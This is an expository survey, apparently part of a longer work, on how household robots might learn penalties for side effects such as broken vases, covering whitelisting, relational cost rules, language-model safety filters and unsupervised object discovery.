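Whitelisting depends on the categories staying the same, but a robot that keeps learning may revise them. In Turner's example, the list does not permit floor → tiles, so the robot is penalized for breaking up a tiled floor. If it later comes to see the floor as many separate tiles, it can pry them up without penalty, because no object changes category. AI safety researchers call this an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent changes its account of what the world consists of and it becomes unclear how its old goals apply.

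Splitting a category is safer than merging two. If the robot splits "vase" into "tall vase" and "squat vase", breaking either is still unlisted, and at worst the robot loses permissions it had for vases in general. If it merges "vase" with "flowerpot", the permission to smash flowerpots extends to vases. If it merges "vase" and "shards" into "ceramic", breaking a vase no longer counts as a change at all. Learned weights have a similar weakness. After a split, both new categories can keep the old weight of 10, but if the robot merges vases at 10 with flowerpots at 0, no single weight fits both.

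Turner was optimistic at first, because a sensible revision should give the same world the same score as before. A designer could check this by rescoring old demonstrations and accidents after each revision, though the check would catch the floor problem only if the records included a damaged floor. But Turner concluded that it would be hard to prove a whitelist safe under revision, even with a correct translation from the old categories to the new. One reader doubted that a designer could identify the part of a system that holds its categories.

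The floor can cause problems even if the robot learns nothing new. Turner's method assumes that the robot doesn't have to identify objects at several levels at once, such as a forest, a tree in it and the tree's bark. But people treat a floor as one object when they walk on it and as hundreds when they repair it.

### Damage that leaves the category alone

A robot can erase a hard drive by passing a strong magnet over it. Whitelisting applies no penalty because the object is still a hard drive, and Turner did not see a sensible way to represent the loss even in a latent space. Misplaced objects raise a similar problem. If the robot drops the goblet down a well, the goblet may stay intact and keep its category, but its owner can't get it back. When a reader raised this kind of case, Turner said he had not thought of it.

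*Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen et al., 2022) defines epistemic side effects as unintended changes to agents' knowledge or beliefs, and describes a way to avoid harmful ones in some cases. For instance, a robot that moves the goblet to another cupboard leaves the goblet's owner with a false belief about where it is, even though no object has changed category.

Some physical damage can also escape the penalty. The method discounts shifts in belief that look like sensor noise, so a robot could avoid the penalty by doing damage slowly. The robot must also keep track of objects it can't see. Otherwise it might push a vase off the back of a shelf, look away, and later treat the shards as a new object that had always been in pieces.

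The opposite error is to penalize the robot when nothing has happened to the object. Suppose the robot sees something in a dark corner and thinks it is equally likely to be a vase or a cup. After turning on the light, it is 90 percent sure the object is a vase. This moves a probability of 0.4 from cup to vase, and a list of permitted changes is unlikely to include that shift. One critic of the proposal warned that penalizing shifts in belief could reward an agent for learning as little as possible. Turner had noticed this too, but regarded it as part of the wider problem of getting agents to want accurate information. The error is particularly important for new instances, because the robot should look more closely at unfamiliar objects.

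### Changes that other people make

The same critic thought the most serious problem was that a penalty on every unlisted change gives the robot a reason to stop other people from making such changes. For example, it may try to stop its owner from throwing away an old vase. Turner calls such an agent clingy, and warned that its easiest strategy might be to put objects into protective storage before starting its task. The critic argued that adding a safeguard to a well-behaved system should not make it behave badly.

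One remedy is to penalize only changes that would not have happened if the robot had done nothing. This requires predicting what would have happened without the robot's actions. Turner thought it would help but not be enough, because people respond to what robots do. If a robot clears the kitchen table and the owner then decides to use the table to cut up an old shirt for rags, the robot is penalized for her decision, because the shirt would have survived if the robot had done nothing. Exempting everything people do is no better, since the robot could then avoid penalties by getting people to do the damage.

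Some indirect evidence suggests that penalizing an agent for all change handicaps it. One method that Turner and colleagues tested in their grid game penalized the agent whenever cells differed from their starting values. In levels where nothing changed unless the agent intervened, this kept side effects low, but the agent earned somewhat less reward. In levels where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. The method had no list of permitted changes, so the result applies to whitelisting only by analogy.

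By September 2018, Turner had moved on to attainable utility preservation, the goal-based penalty that he and his colleagues later tested in the same grid game.

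## Costs that depend on relations between objects

Whitelisting and the weighted sum both evaluate objects one at a time, but some harms depend on two objects together. Nobody minds if a robot carries a cup of water across a bare desk, but if it carries the cup over an open laptop, a slip could ruin the laptop. The owner then has reason to object even though no object has broken or changed category.

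A fixed penalty for carrying liquid above electronics is useful because rare spills are hard to predict. In principle, the robot could instead predict the chance of a spill and count the expected damage. If carrying liquid above a laptop has a 2 percent chance of ruining it, and the loss would cost the owner 500, the expected damage is 10. A fixed penalty of 10 produces much the same behavior without the prediction.

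### A rule with variables

Such a penalty can take the form

*C(s)* = *w* · *N*[holds(*x*) ∧ contains_liquid(*x*) ∧ electronic(*y*) ∧ above(*x*, *y*)],

where ∧ means "and", *w* is the penalty, and *N* counts the pairs of objects *x* and *y* in state *s* for which the whole statement is true.

The variables *x* and *y* can stand for any object. Suppose the robot is holding a mug of tea, and on the desk are a metal tray and a laptop it has never seen. When the mug passes over the laptop, all four predicates are true of that pair and the cost is *w*. When it passes over the tray, electronic(*y*) is false and the cost is 0. The robot may have learned *w* from a complaint about a different cup and a different laptop, and it needs no further learning to apply *w* to this one. Logicians call such a rule *lifted* because it mentions no particular object.

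A sum of separate costs for the two objects cannot reproduce the rule. Suppose the cost were *f*(held object) + *g*(object underneath). The owner wants a cost of 10 for water over the laptop, and 0 for water over the tray, a dry sponge over the laptop and a dry sponge over the tray. Under the sum, the costs of water over the laptop and sponge over the tray must add up to the same total as the costs of the other two combinations, because both totals equal *f*(water) + *f*(sponge) + *g*(laptop) + *g*(tray). But the owner's costs give 10 for the first total and 0 for the second. A designer can avoid the contradiction by supplying features that describe an object's surroundings, as with the vase on carpet, but then has to think of each combination in advance.

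The choice of predicates determines which new objects the penalty covers. With electronic(*y*), it extends to tablets and game consoles that nobody has complained about, and also to a waterproof speaker, which doesn't need it. With laptop(*y*), it would cover only new laptops.

Each condition is also another opportunity for error. If the robot judges each of the four predicates correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it recognizes a real hazard only about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). But false alarms become rarer, because every condition has to appear true before the penalty applies.

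The stacked plates need a similar rule that adds a penalty whenever pulls(*x*), on(*y*, *x*) and fragile(*y*) are all true. The same rule applies to a goblet on a tray.

A cost computed only from the final state can miss a risky order of actions. For example, a robot that moves the lower of two stacked plates first may, by luck, break neither. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests robot planners on this kind of problem in simulated homes. Each safety condition belongs to a risky action and must hold in the state just before the robot takes that action. In 248 of the 507 tasks, the risk comes from one object supporting, containing or being close to another. The other 259 are controls.

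The seven vision-language models tested, which take both images and text as input, often completed these tasks unsafely. The best model finished 91 percent of the control tasks safely. The models finished 52 to 73 percent of the relational tasks, but finished only 16 to 40 percent safely. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, about 97 percent of the completed control tasks were safe, compared with about 51 percent of the completed relational tasks. The drop for GPT-5.4 was smaller, from about 70 to 55 percent, partly because it was less safe on the controls. Newer models may do better. The benchmark tests plans rather than cost functions, but the results show that a system can recognize the objects and complete the task while ignoring the relation that makes an action dangerous.

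### Learning relational rewards from demonstrations

The aim is to learn rules like the laptop rule from people's behavior rather than write them by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator acts well according to that function. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains* (2015), Munzer, Piot and colleagues introduced the first such method for states that consist of true predicates. They tested it in the blocks world, a standard toy problem in which an agent moves blocks. Its predicates include on(*X*, *Y*) and clear(*X*), which is true when nothing lies on block *X*. The tasks include *stack*, which is to put all the blocks in a single tower, and *unstack*, which is to put them all on the floor.

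The method begins with classification. From demonstrations, it learns a score *q(s, a)* that is highest for the action the demonstrator chose in each state. The classifier consists of decision trees whose questions are predicates with variables, such as whether any block lies on another. Munzer and colleagues then treat the score as a Q-value, so subtracting the discounted value of what follows leaves the immediate reward:

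*R(s, a)* = *q(s, a)* − *γ* Σ *P(s′ | s, a)* max_b *q(s′, b)*.

Here *P* is the probability of reaching state *s′*, *b* is the next action, *γ* is the discount on future rewards, and the sum runs over all possible next states. If the agent doesn't know *P*, it can estimate the reward from recorded moves, including random ones.

The next step is reward shaping. Adding a number *t(s)* that depends only on the state does not change the ranking of actions in that state, so many scores fit the same demonstrations equally well. The method searches for the *t* that makes the rewards cluster around a few values, which a small tree can represent more accurately.

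The last step is a regression that fits one relational decision tree to the estimated rewards. This tree becomes the learned reward function. It can test predicates and count the objects for which a predicate is true.

In most experiments, Munzer and colleagues used 15 demonstrations and 300 random moves, then changed the number of blocks between training and test. The reward for stacking transferred with almost no loss, but the reward for unstacking did much worse when all the training examples had the same number of blocks. When trained on four blocks, the method usually learned either that four blocks should be clear or that no block should lie on another. Both are correct for four blocks, but with six, the first would reward leaving two blocks on top of others.

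Training on a mixture of four-block and five-block examples fixed the problem. A penalty for broken vases could fail in the same way. If every training room held exactly four vases, "four vases are whole" and "no vase is broken" would fit the feedback equally well, but only the second would work in a room with six vases.

The rewards learned from the mixture also worked with 15 blocks, which have 6.6 × 10¹³ states, compared with 501 for five blocks. When Munzer and colleagues limited the reward trees to two levels of questions, a planner using the learned rewards reached the goal and stayed there in more than 95 percent of trials.

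Learning a reward transferred no better than copying the demonstrator's actions when only the number of blocks changed. It transferred better when the researchers made one block immovable, so that the tower had to stand on it. An agent with the learned reward could adapt through practice, while the imitator continued to do badly. This is a reason to learn a penalty rather than a list of safe motions, since a household robot will also encounter obstacles that were absent from its demonstrations. But the researchers supplied the predicates and the blocks differed only in color, so the experiments did not test whether a robot could recognize an unfamiliar object.

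In *Generalized Inverse Planning*, Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020) also learned rules with variables, but allowed the reward to depend on the order of events. Their method learns to rank states so that later states in a demonstration score higher than earlier ones. It builds the ranking from statements about, for example, the number of torches picked up, and tries simple statements before complex ones.

In arguing for including order, they identify a difficulty with penalties learned from demonstrations. An agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and should avoid a bad state on the way, but even the right move has a probability *p* of landing it in that state. When *p* is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the right move the best choice. When *p* is 0.3, the penalty has to exceed 0.48. Demonstrations at 0.1 therefore look the same whether the penalty is 0.2 or 10. In the experiment, a standard method of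 inverse reinforcement learning produced perfect behavior at 0.1 but failed at 0.3, while the new method succeeded at both. Below 0.24 the two methods hardly differed, and above 0.85 neither learned anything useful.

For the same reason, watching someone steer a cup around a laptop may reveal only a minimum for the penalty. A penalty set at that minimum might be enough for a steady robot but not for one with a shakier arm. This problem doesn't arise when people complain and describe how bad the harm was.

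Xie and colleagues also changed the objects between demonstration and test. In one test, a learner watched someone collect torches, bamboo and clay from three places with five objects each, and then faced six in each place. Both methods still collected the right numbers, but only the new one kept the demonstrated order once the environment stopped enforcing it. In another test, the new method learned to fold clothes from 15 demonstrations and then folded unseen garments with different outlines. The researchers show examples of these folds but report no success rate. They supplied the basic predicates and ignored recognition errors, so the learner received a correct description of a new shirt's edges and corners.

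### Rewards for pairs of touching objects

Agnew and Domingos (2021), in *Relevance-Guided Modeling of Object Dynamics for Reinforcement Learning*, started from images and assumed that objects affect each other only when they touch. Their reward model is

*R(o, a)* = (1/*n*) Σ *R*ᵢⱼ(*o*ᵢⱼ, *a*),

where the sum runs over the *n* pairs of objects in contact, and *o*ᵢⱼ describes the positions and motions of the two objects in a pair.

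Because vision software often splits an object into pieces or loses track of it, the system has to decide which pieces belong together. It merges two pieces if one shared model predicts their motion, the rewards and the expected future rewards about as well as separate models do. This lets it match a new object to an old one that behaved similarly, even if they look different.

In the most relevant test, the agent controlled a ball on a simulated table and lost a point whenever that ball touched certain others. The researchers changed the balls' colors, sizes and starting positions after each episode. Their agent averaged −8.5 points, compared with −15.7 for a standard deep learning agent that had 50 times as much experience, and −32.3 for random actions. Without the merging step, their agent averaged −25.3. Scores varied widely between runs. When the balls kept the same appearance, the standard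 agent did better, averaging −12.0 to their agent's −17.7.

This comes close to transferring a penalty to new instances, but the agent could watch the objects move. A vase on a windowsill stays still until something hits it, so its behavior would reveal little about whether it resembles the vases that broke. The system also merges objects into the background if they don't help it predict motion or reward, and this could happen to a vase nobody has complained about.

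The formula would also need changes for household harms. A cup passing above a laptop does not touch it, so the pair adds nothing to the cost until water spills. Taking the mean also dilutes serious harms. If one contact has a reward of −10 and four others have 0, the mean is −2, even though the other four contacts do not reduce the damage.

More recent work has combined relational rules with better perception and planning. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a short program from a few demonstrations. The program takes a scene graph as input and can express subgoals, an order of steps, and continuous constraints. The method judges candidate programs by how well an imperfect planner following them would reproduce the demonstrations. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) combines relational reinforcement learning with object-centric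 representations and lets the agent ask an expert for guidance, using a model of its uncertainty about what to do. Both are mainly about performing tasks. Ngui and colleagues, who moved a laptop to teach an arm to avoid it, came closer to learning a relational penalty from feedback. Several robot-safety systems instead get the rules from a language model.

### The semantic safety filter

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a filter that checks each movement command before the robot carries it out. The command can come from a person with a controller or from a learned policy. The filter changes the command only as much as necessary to keep, for example, a cup of water from passing above a laptop.

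The system first maps the scene from about 50 to 200 images that record color and distance. Segmentation software divides each image into regions. CLIP, a network that represents pictures and words as vectors in the same space, then turns each region into a vector. The system uses these vectors and the regions' locations to match views of the same object. This gives each object a cloud of three-dimensional points and a vector.

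The system labels an object by comparing its vector with the vectors for the category names in ScanNet200, a dataset of indoor scenes, and picking the closest name. A laptop not encountered before therefore gets the same rules as any other laptop, provided "laptop" is the closest match. An object whose correct name is missing from the list still gets a label and the rules the language model gives for that label.

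The language model, GPT-4o, receives a description of the scene, the object in the robot's hand and the label of another object. It judges whether a given spatial relation between the two objects would be unsafe. The system repeats each question and takes the majority answer. For a cup of water and a laptop, the unsafe pairs include (laptop, above). The model also judges whether the robot should approach an object cautiously and whether it may rotate what it is holding. In the laptop rule, the language model determines which combinations of *x*, *y* and relation receive a penalty, without human demonstrations or negative feedback.

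Each unsafe relation then becomes a region that the robot's gripper must not enter. To forbid the space above a laptop, the system copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth shape around both sets. It uses superquadrics, a family of shapes that includes ellipsoids and rounded boxes. A function *g* gives a value below 1 inside the shape, 1 on its surface and more than 1 outside. For an ellipsoid with its center at zero, for example,

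*g* = (*x*/*a*)² + (*y*/*b*)² + (*z*/*c*)²,

where *x*, *y* and *z* are now the gripper's coordinates and *a*, *b* and *c* set the size of the ellipsoid. Complicated objects get several shapes, such as one for a laptop's keyboard and another for its screen.

The filter uses *h* = *g* − 1 as a measure of how far the gripper is from the forbidden region, and limits how fast *h* can fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*).

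In one demonstration, *α*(*h*) was *h*² for ordinary movement and *h*²/4 for cautious movement. When *h* is 0.4, it may fall by up to 0.16 per second in ordinary movement but only 0.04 in cautious movement. It must not fall at all at the boundary, where *h* is 0. The filter runs 45 times a second. Each time, it finds the joint velocities closest to the commanded ones that satisfy this condition for every forbidden region and also stay within limits that prevent collisions.

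A forbidden region behaves like an infinitely large penalty, so no reward for speed can justify crossing it. This works for keeping a cup of water away from a laptop if there is another route, but it doesn't suit an owner who would accept a small risk to finish an urgent task. The limit on rotation is softer because it is a finite penalty. In one test, it reduced the median speed of the gripper's rotation by about 75 percent.

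### What the filter's tests measured

Brunke and colleagues compared the language model's constraints against a set of more than 50 correct ones, which included objects and scenes from outside the robot experiments. They measured precision, the share of proposed constraints that were correct, and recall, the share of correct constraints that the model proposed. When a single prompt asked for all the constraints at once, precision was 29 percent and recall was 78 percent. Asking about one constraint at a time raised precision to 60 percent and recall to 99 percent.

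If there were 50 correct constraints, those rates would mean the single prompt found 39 and added about 95 unnecessary ones, while separate prompts found nearly all 50 and added about 33. Missing a real hazard is usually worse than avoiding a harmless area, so the change is a clear improvement, though the remaining needless restrictions could make it hard for a robot to move around a crowded table. The researchers adjusted the final prompt until it did well enough on this validation set, so its accuracy on new cases may be lower.

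In the main robot experiment, people steered an arm through 40 trajectories with each version of the controls. The arm carried a cup of water, a lit candle, a knife, a dry sponge or nothing, in three scenes. When it carried the cup of water near a laptop and books, it violated some constraint in 59 percent of time steps without a filter, and in 42 percent with a filter that prevented only collisions and other purely geometric violations. With the semantic filter, the arm violated no constraint in any of the 40 trajectories.

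Brunke and colleagues counted violations against the constraints that their own system generated. If the system had mistaken the laptop for a tray, and the language model had not flagged carrying water over a tray as dangerous, the arm could have carried water over the laptop without it counting as a violation. A needless constraint would also have counted as a success as long as the arm obeyed it. The result is good evidence that the filter enforces its constraints on a real robot, but the evidence that those constraints are correct comes from the benchmark, where precision was 60 percent.

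In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a later system that gives the model the image and the task instead of a list of labels. They point out that a language model working from labels has only the information the labels convey. Their system first checks whether to refuse the task, since some tasks, such as heating a metal cup in a microwave, are unsafe whatever route the robot takes. If it accepts the task, it lists pairs of objects with a hazard and a relation to avoid, such as (cup, laptop, spill, avoid above). It then checks whether the corners or sides of a box around the held object enter the forbidden region, because part of a cup can be over the laptop while the gripper is still outside that region.

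### The vocabulary of relations

A rule with variables extends easily to new objects, but each relation in it needs a definition that the robot can check. The filter of Brunke and colleagues has 12 spatial relations. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues use five: above, below, inside, between and collision. CORE, the navigation system that Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues present in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), uses four: on, near, around and between. A model may recognize a hazard that none of these relations can express.

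Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared free-form prompts with their own set of functions, which make the model choose from a short, fixed list of relations. GPT-4o missed 25.0 percent of hazards with the prompts and 7.5 percent with the functions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 0.7 to 23.6 percent. The functions also changed the whole format of the answer, so the list of relations may not explain that increase. Still, the results show that a structure that helps one model can cause another to miss hazards.

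*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a simple spatial rule fails. A robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot follows a rule that its arm must keep a certain distance from the pitcher. When it lifts the lamp, the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher to the floor, although the arm never came near the pitcher.

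One could add a penalty that applies when moves(*x*), cord_of(*c*, *x*), looped_round(*c*, *y*) and fragile(*y*) are all true. Because *x*, *c* and *y* are variables, this rule would cover any lamp and any pitcher. But the systems above have no relation for a looped cord, and adding its name to a list would not be enough. Brunke and colleagues turn each spatial relation into a region the gripper must avoid, and no such region can express that the robot may touch the lamp but must not pull it. Another household might have a tablecloth under the goblet, which would need another relation.

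One remedy is to let the robot invent predicates. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) applies this idea to planning. In one domain, the method was trained on four or five blocks and tested on six or seven. The real-robot experiments used 20 demonstrations for each domain. Pix2Pred, an earlier method in the comparison, had trouble inventing a predicate for an empty hand and labeling whether the robot was near a box, so the researchers gave some of its variants correct predicates. Even a better method would probably learn relations that help with the demonstrated tasks, so it would be unlikely to invent looped_round if nobody demonstrated moving a lamp with a tangled cord.

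A broader predicate, would_move(*x*, *y*), could be true whenever moving *x* would also move *y*. It would cover the cord, the tablecloth and the stacked plates with one rule, but the robot would have to predict physical effects instead of reading a relation from the objects' positions. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of prediction with a safety filter. A vision-language model predicts events such as an object losing its support or hitting another, and the filter checks whether a backup maneuver would avoid the objects' predicted paths. In simulations with a four-legged robot, 99.3 percent of episodes were safe, compared with 43.3 percent for a filter that used only the current positions of obstacles. The comparison favored prediction because the tests involved falling fixtures and other hazards that current positions do not reveal. The filter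 protected the robot rather than the objects around it, and the tests did not include tangled cords.

Tsai and colleagues distinguish two ways the robot can fail with the lamp. It may not notice that the cord is around the handle, or it may notice but fail to predict the pull, turn it into a suitable constraint, or enforce that constraint. More accurate control helps only with enforcement. They report that in 30 trials with a four-legged robot, CORE failed because it misunderstood the situation or misplaced a boundary, never because it failed to enforce a correct boundary.

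If the robot cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle, Tsai and colleagues recommend that it look from another angle or ask before moving the lamp. They also propose a test, which they have not yet run, that changes only whether moving the lamp would pull the pitcher. The request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same. A cost function whose only relation is the distance between arm and pitcher would assign the same penalty in both cases.

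## Finding objects and categories without labels

The cost functions described so far start from scenes that a programmer, a simulator or segmentation software has already divided into objects. A robot can also learn from unlabeled images how to divide scenes itself. It has to learn where one object ends and the next begins, and which objects are of the same kind. Most object discovery methods learn only to separate the objects.

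The main experiments in this area measure how well trained agents perform tasks. These experiments don't train a penalty for side effects, so any conclusions about penalties are inferences.

### How slots divide an image

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced a method in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* that *QASA* (2026) describes as mainstream. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one location. The method also fills a fixed number of slots with random numbers from one shared distribution. It then refines the slots over several rounds, three in the original training runs.

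In each round, the network computes a score *m*ᵢⱼ for how well location *i* matches slot *j*, and turns the scores into shares:

*A*ᵢⱼ = exp(*m*ᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*m*ᵢₗ),

where the sum runs over all the slots. The shares at each location add up to 1, so one slot can gain a larger share of a location only if others lose some of theirs. This is the sense in which slots "compete", and it also means that the network cannot ignore any part of the image.

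Each slot then receives a weighted average of the features,

*u*ⱼ = Σᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ *v*ᵢ / Σᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ,

where *v*ᵢ is a transformed version of the feature vector at location *i*. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous contents to produce the new contents. Every slot goes through the same network.

Suppose an image has only three locations, two on a vase and one on a table, and there are two slots. The first vase location scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B, which gives shares of 0.88 and 0.12. The second scores 1 and 0, for shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The table scores 0 and 2, for shares of 0.12 and 0.88. Slot A's average is about 93 percent vase, and slot B's is about 69 percent table. In the next round, slot A will probably match the vase locations better and slot B will match them worse, so the division between the slots becomes clearer. In the original experiments,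 a slot often still covered parts of several objects after the first round, but covered only one object by the second.

The process resembles k-means, a standard way of grouping data points around moving centers. Here the slots are the centers, and the main difference is that the network learns how to measure similarity and how to update each center.

The network receives no object labels. During training, a decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask that determines how much the slot contributes to each pixel. The system combines the pictures, and the squared difference between the result and the original image is the only training signal. Dividing the image by object probably helps because a short vector can describe one whole blue vase more easily than half a vase and half a plate.

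Locatello and colleagues measured how well the resulting masks matched the true objects on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect match. On computer-generated scenes of up to six simple solids, the score was 98.8. It was 98.5 when they trained the network on gray versions, so color was not essential for these scenes. On flat shapes, the score was 91.3 in color but 69.4 when all the shapes were white on black. A network trained on scenes of up to six solids also divided scenes of up to ten well when the researchers gave it more slots. The researchers expected complicated backgrounds and textures, which are common in real photographs, to cause trouble.

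### A slot has no name

Slots have no category labels, so the slot for the vase on the windowsill encodes one object's color, shape and position, but not that it is a vase.

A slot's number doesn't identify its object either, because the slots start with random contents. The vase may end up in slot 3 in one image and slot 5 in the next. Locatello and colleagues chose this design because slots that specialized in particular classes might generalize worse. A cost function therefore has to compute the penalty from what a slot contains, rather than attach a penalty of 10 to slot 3.

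Labels would solve the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network on the correct answers to predict each object's shape, material, color and size from its slot. Such a network could in principle distinguish a ceramic vase from a plastic one, but somebody would have to label the materials first.

Without labels, the similarity between slots has to be computed from the slots themselves, and it may reflect the wrong features. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing methods based on Slot Attention lack high-level information about meaning and depend too much on low-level features. If so, the slot for a green vase may be closer to the slot for a green bottle than to the slot for a blue vase. Some newer versions of Slot Attention, such as DINOSAUR, reconstruct the features of a large pretrained vision network instead of pixels,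 which helps them work on real images.

### One object per grid cell

*SPACE* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) instead divides the image into a grid, such as 16 by 16, and looks for at most one object near each cell. For each cell, it estimates whether there is an object, its position and size, how near it is compared with objects that overlap it, and what it looks like. The position and size define a box. The system crops the image to this box and encodes the crop as a vector that describes the object's appearance.

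A separate module divides the rest of the image into a few background segments, such as walls and floor. Like Slot Attention, the model learns by reconstructing the image, along with a training term that keeps its estimates close to the designers' prior assumptions.

SPACE is convenient for a cost computed object by object because it indicates whether each cell contains an object and gives each object's location. It also handles many objects at once. In artificial rooms with 18 to 24 objects, its counting error rate was about 4 percent, similar to that of an earlier method that processed the cells one after another and was much slower to train.

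The boxes also depend on the object size that the designer assumes. If the designer assumes that objects are small, the system may cover one large object with several boxes, and if the designer assumes that they are large, it may miss small ones. With one penalty per box, the system could penalize the robot twice for a floor vase and not at all for a thimble.

The system also has to decide what counts as background. Lin and colleagues point out that people usually think of the foreground as the part that moves, but that a few motionless things matter too, such as the key in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. SPACE tended to treat these as objects, while the earlier method treated them as background. Most vases never move, and a vase that the system treats as background has no penalty of its own.

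### From objects to categories

Yi and colleagues, whose separate networks for each category were discussed earlier, found those categories without labels. They first let an agent act at random in a game for 100,000 steps and trained SPACE on the recorded images. This gave them many small image cut-outs, each meant to contain one object.

They then used principal component analysis to reduce each cut-out from thousands of pixel values to a few numbers that capture most of the variation, and grouped the cut-outs with k-means. The designer chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm starts with one center for each. It assigns every cut-out to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its cut-outs, and repeats. Each cluster becomes a category, and the background counts as one more. Any other object the agent encounters gets the category with the nearest center.

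That last step determines whether a penalty applies to a new vase. Suppose the simplification leaves two numbers for each cut-out, the first mostly reflecting how blue it is and the second how tall the object is. The three vases the robot broke belong to a cluster centered at (9, 7), and a cluster of green bottles is centered at (1, 8). A new green vase at (2, 7) is 7 from the center of the vases but only about 1.4 from the center of the bottles. The robot therefore classifies it as a bottle, and if bottles have a weight of 1, the predicted cost of breaking it is 1 instead of 10. K-means groups objects by the features that vary most between images, which may not be the ones that matter to the owner.

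The method also gives every object a category, however strange the object is. The crystal goblet would join the nearest cluster, and the robot would have no indication that it had never encountered anything like it. A designer could set a maximum distance and treat anything farther away as unknown. Unknown objects could then receive a flat penalty like the one suggested for unlisted changes.

### Cows, zombies and one network for each

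Yi and colleagues use the categories in two ways. A convolutional network learns to predict the category at each location while it learns the task, which encourages it to represent the differences between categories. The agent then combines each object's features with information about other objects and processes the result with the network for that object's category.

The simpler test was a game called Hunter. The agent earns 1 point for each cow it catches and each zombie it kills, plus 5 for catching every cow and killing every zombie. If a zombie catches the agent, the agent loses 1 point and the game ends. The agent therefore has to chase cows but shoot zombies from a distance. The game has four kinds of object, and k-means with four clusters sorted them all correctly.

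The researchers trained agents in simple scenes and tested them in scenes with four zombies and four cows. Some agents had trained with one animal or zombie at a time, some with one cow and one zombie together, and some with four cows or four zombies but never both. Only the agents with the new method made much progress on the test scenes. Those that had trained with one cow and one zombie even did slightly better than agents trained on the test scenes themselves.

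The separate networks were important for this transfer. When the researchers replaced them with one network for all categories, agents that had never seen cows and zombies together failed almost completely on scenes containing both. The likely reason is that a network used only for zombies performs the same calculation whether or not a cow is nearby, although its input about other objects can still change. Similarly, a penalty function that handles only vases should be less likely to change its result because a fruit bowl has appeared beside one.

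Yi and colleagues also tested what each network had learned. They trained agents on the combined scenes, then disabled the zombie network by replacing it with the background network. The average return fell from 8.27 to 1.17 in scenes with four zombies, but only from 8.29 to 8.13 in scenes with four cows. Disabling the cow network had a weaker effect, lowering the return with four cows from 8.29 to 4.90 and leaving the return with four zombies at about 8.3.

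Most of what the agent had learned about zombies was therefore in one place. If the same were true of penalties, an owner who changed her mind about flowerpots could correct that penalty without affecting the one for vases. But the test removed a whole pattern of behavior, including how to shoot, so it doesn't show how well the agent had learned the penalty for being caught.

The researchers also randomly hid objects that SPACE had found to see how much the agent depended on them. Performance fell as they hid more, but generally stayed above that of an agent that learned about objects from rewards alone. The agent could compensate because it still received the whole image. A cost function that adds up penalties for discovered objects has no other source of information about the objects it misses.

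### Eighteen kinds in eight clusters

The harder test was Crafter, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights enemies. Its score combines the success rates for 22 achievements, such as eating a cow or collecting a diamond, and gives extra credit for progress on difficult ones.

After 25 million steps, Yi and colleagues' agent scored 12.31. An agent that learned about objects from rewards alone scored 4.22, and one that used the discovered objects directly as its only input scored 3.94. Yi and colleagues' agent ate a cow in 67 percent of games, compared with 8 percent for the rewards-only agent and 12 percent for the agent that used the objects directly.

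The gap is smaller than it looks, because the two comparison agents were weak. *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game Crafter* (Stanić, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports scores of 10.3 and 11.6 for ordinary agents that were tuned but had no object discovery, after only one million steps. The two studies may have differed in other ways, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the result in Crafter is probably much weaker evidence for categories than the transfer in Hunter.

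The clustering also showed its limits in Crafter, which has 18 kinds of object and terrain. Yi and colleagues used eight clusters, so some clusters contained several kinds. SPACE missed other kinds altogether. Some of these were rare in the recordings of random play; a diamond, for instance, appeared about once in 400 images. SPACE also missed the agent's own figure, apparently because it treated a figure that is always in the center of the picture as background.

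Merging kinds did not prevent the agent from learning the game, but it would be more serious when learning a penalty. Suppose one cluster contains ceramic vases, which carry a penalty of 10 if broken, and three times as many plastic bottles, which carry none. If the robot sets the cluster's weight by averaging accurate feedback on randomly chosen members, it will get about 2.5. It will then break a vase to save three steps and walk two extra steps to avoid breaking a bottle. People would say the robot had confused two kinds of object, but in the earlier derivation this error counts as within-category spread.

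Using more clusters reduces this problem, but the robot then needs feedback on each one. If it sorts its vases into five clusters by color, a complaint about a blue vase no longer protects a green one. Yi and colleagues suggest choosing the number of clusters from prior knowledge of how many kinds there are, or from measures of how well separated the clusters are. Neither method accounts for how bad it would be to damage the objects. A robot could instead start with many small clusters and merge the ones that receive similar penalties, but it would first need some feedback on each cluster.

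Rare objects are a particular concern in a home. A robot that learns categories from recordings of ordinary days will have thousands of images of mugs and chairs, but perhaps only a few of a crystal goblet that is used just at Christmas.

### Objects that look new

The transfer in Hunter involved new numbers and combinations of objects, but all the zombies looked alike. Yi and colleagues name the lack of tests on new instances as the main limitation of their study. They expected that an agent would have to interact with an object that looked very different from the old ones and work out its category from what happened.

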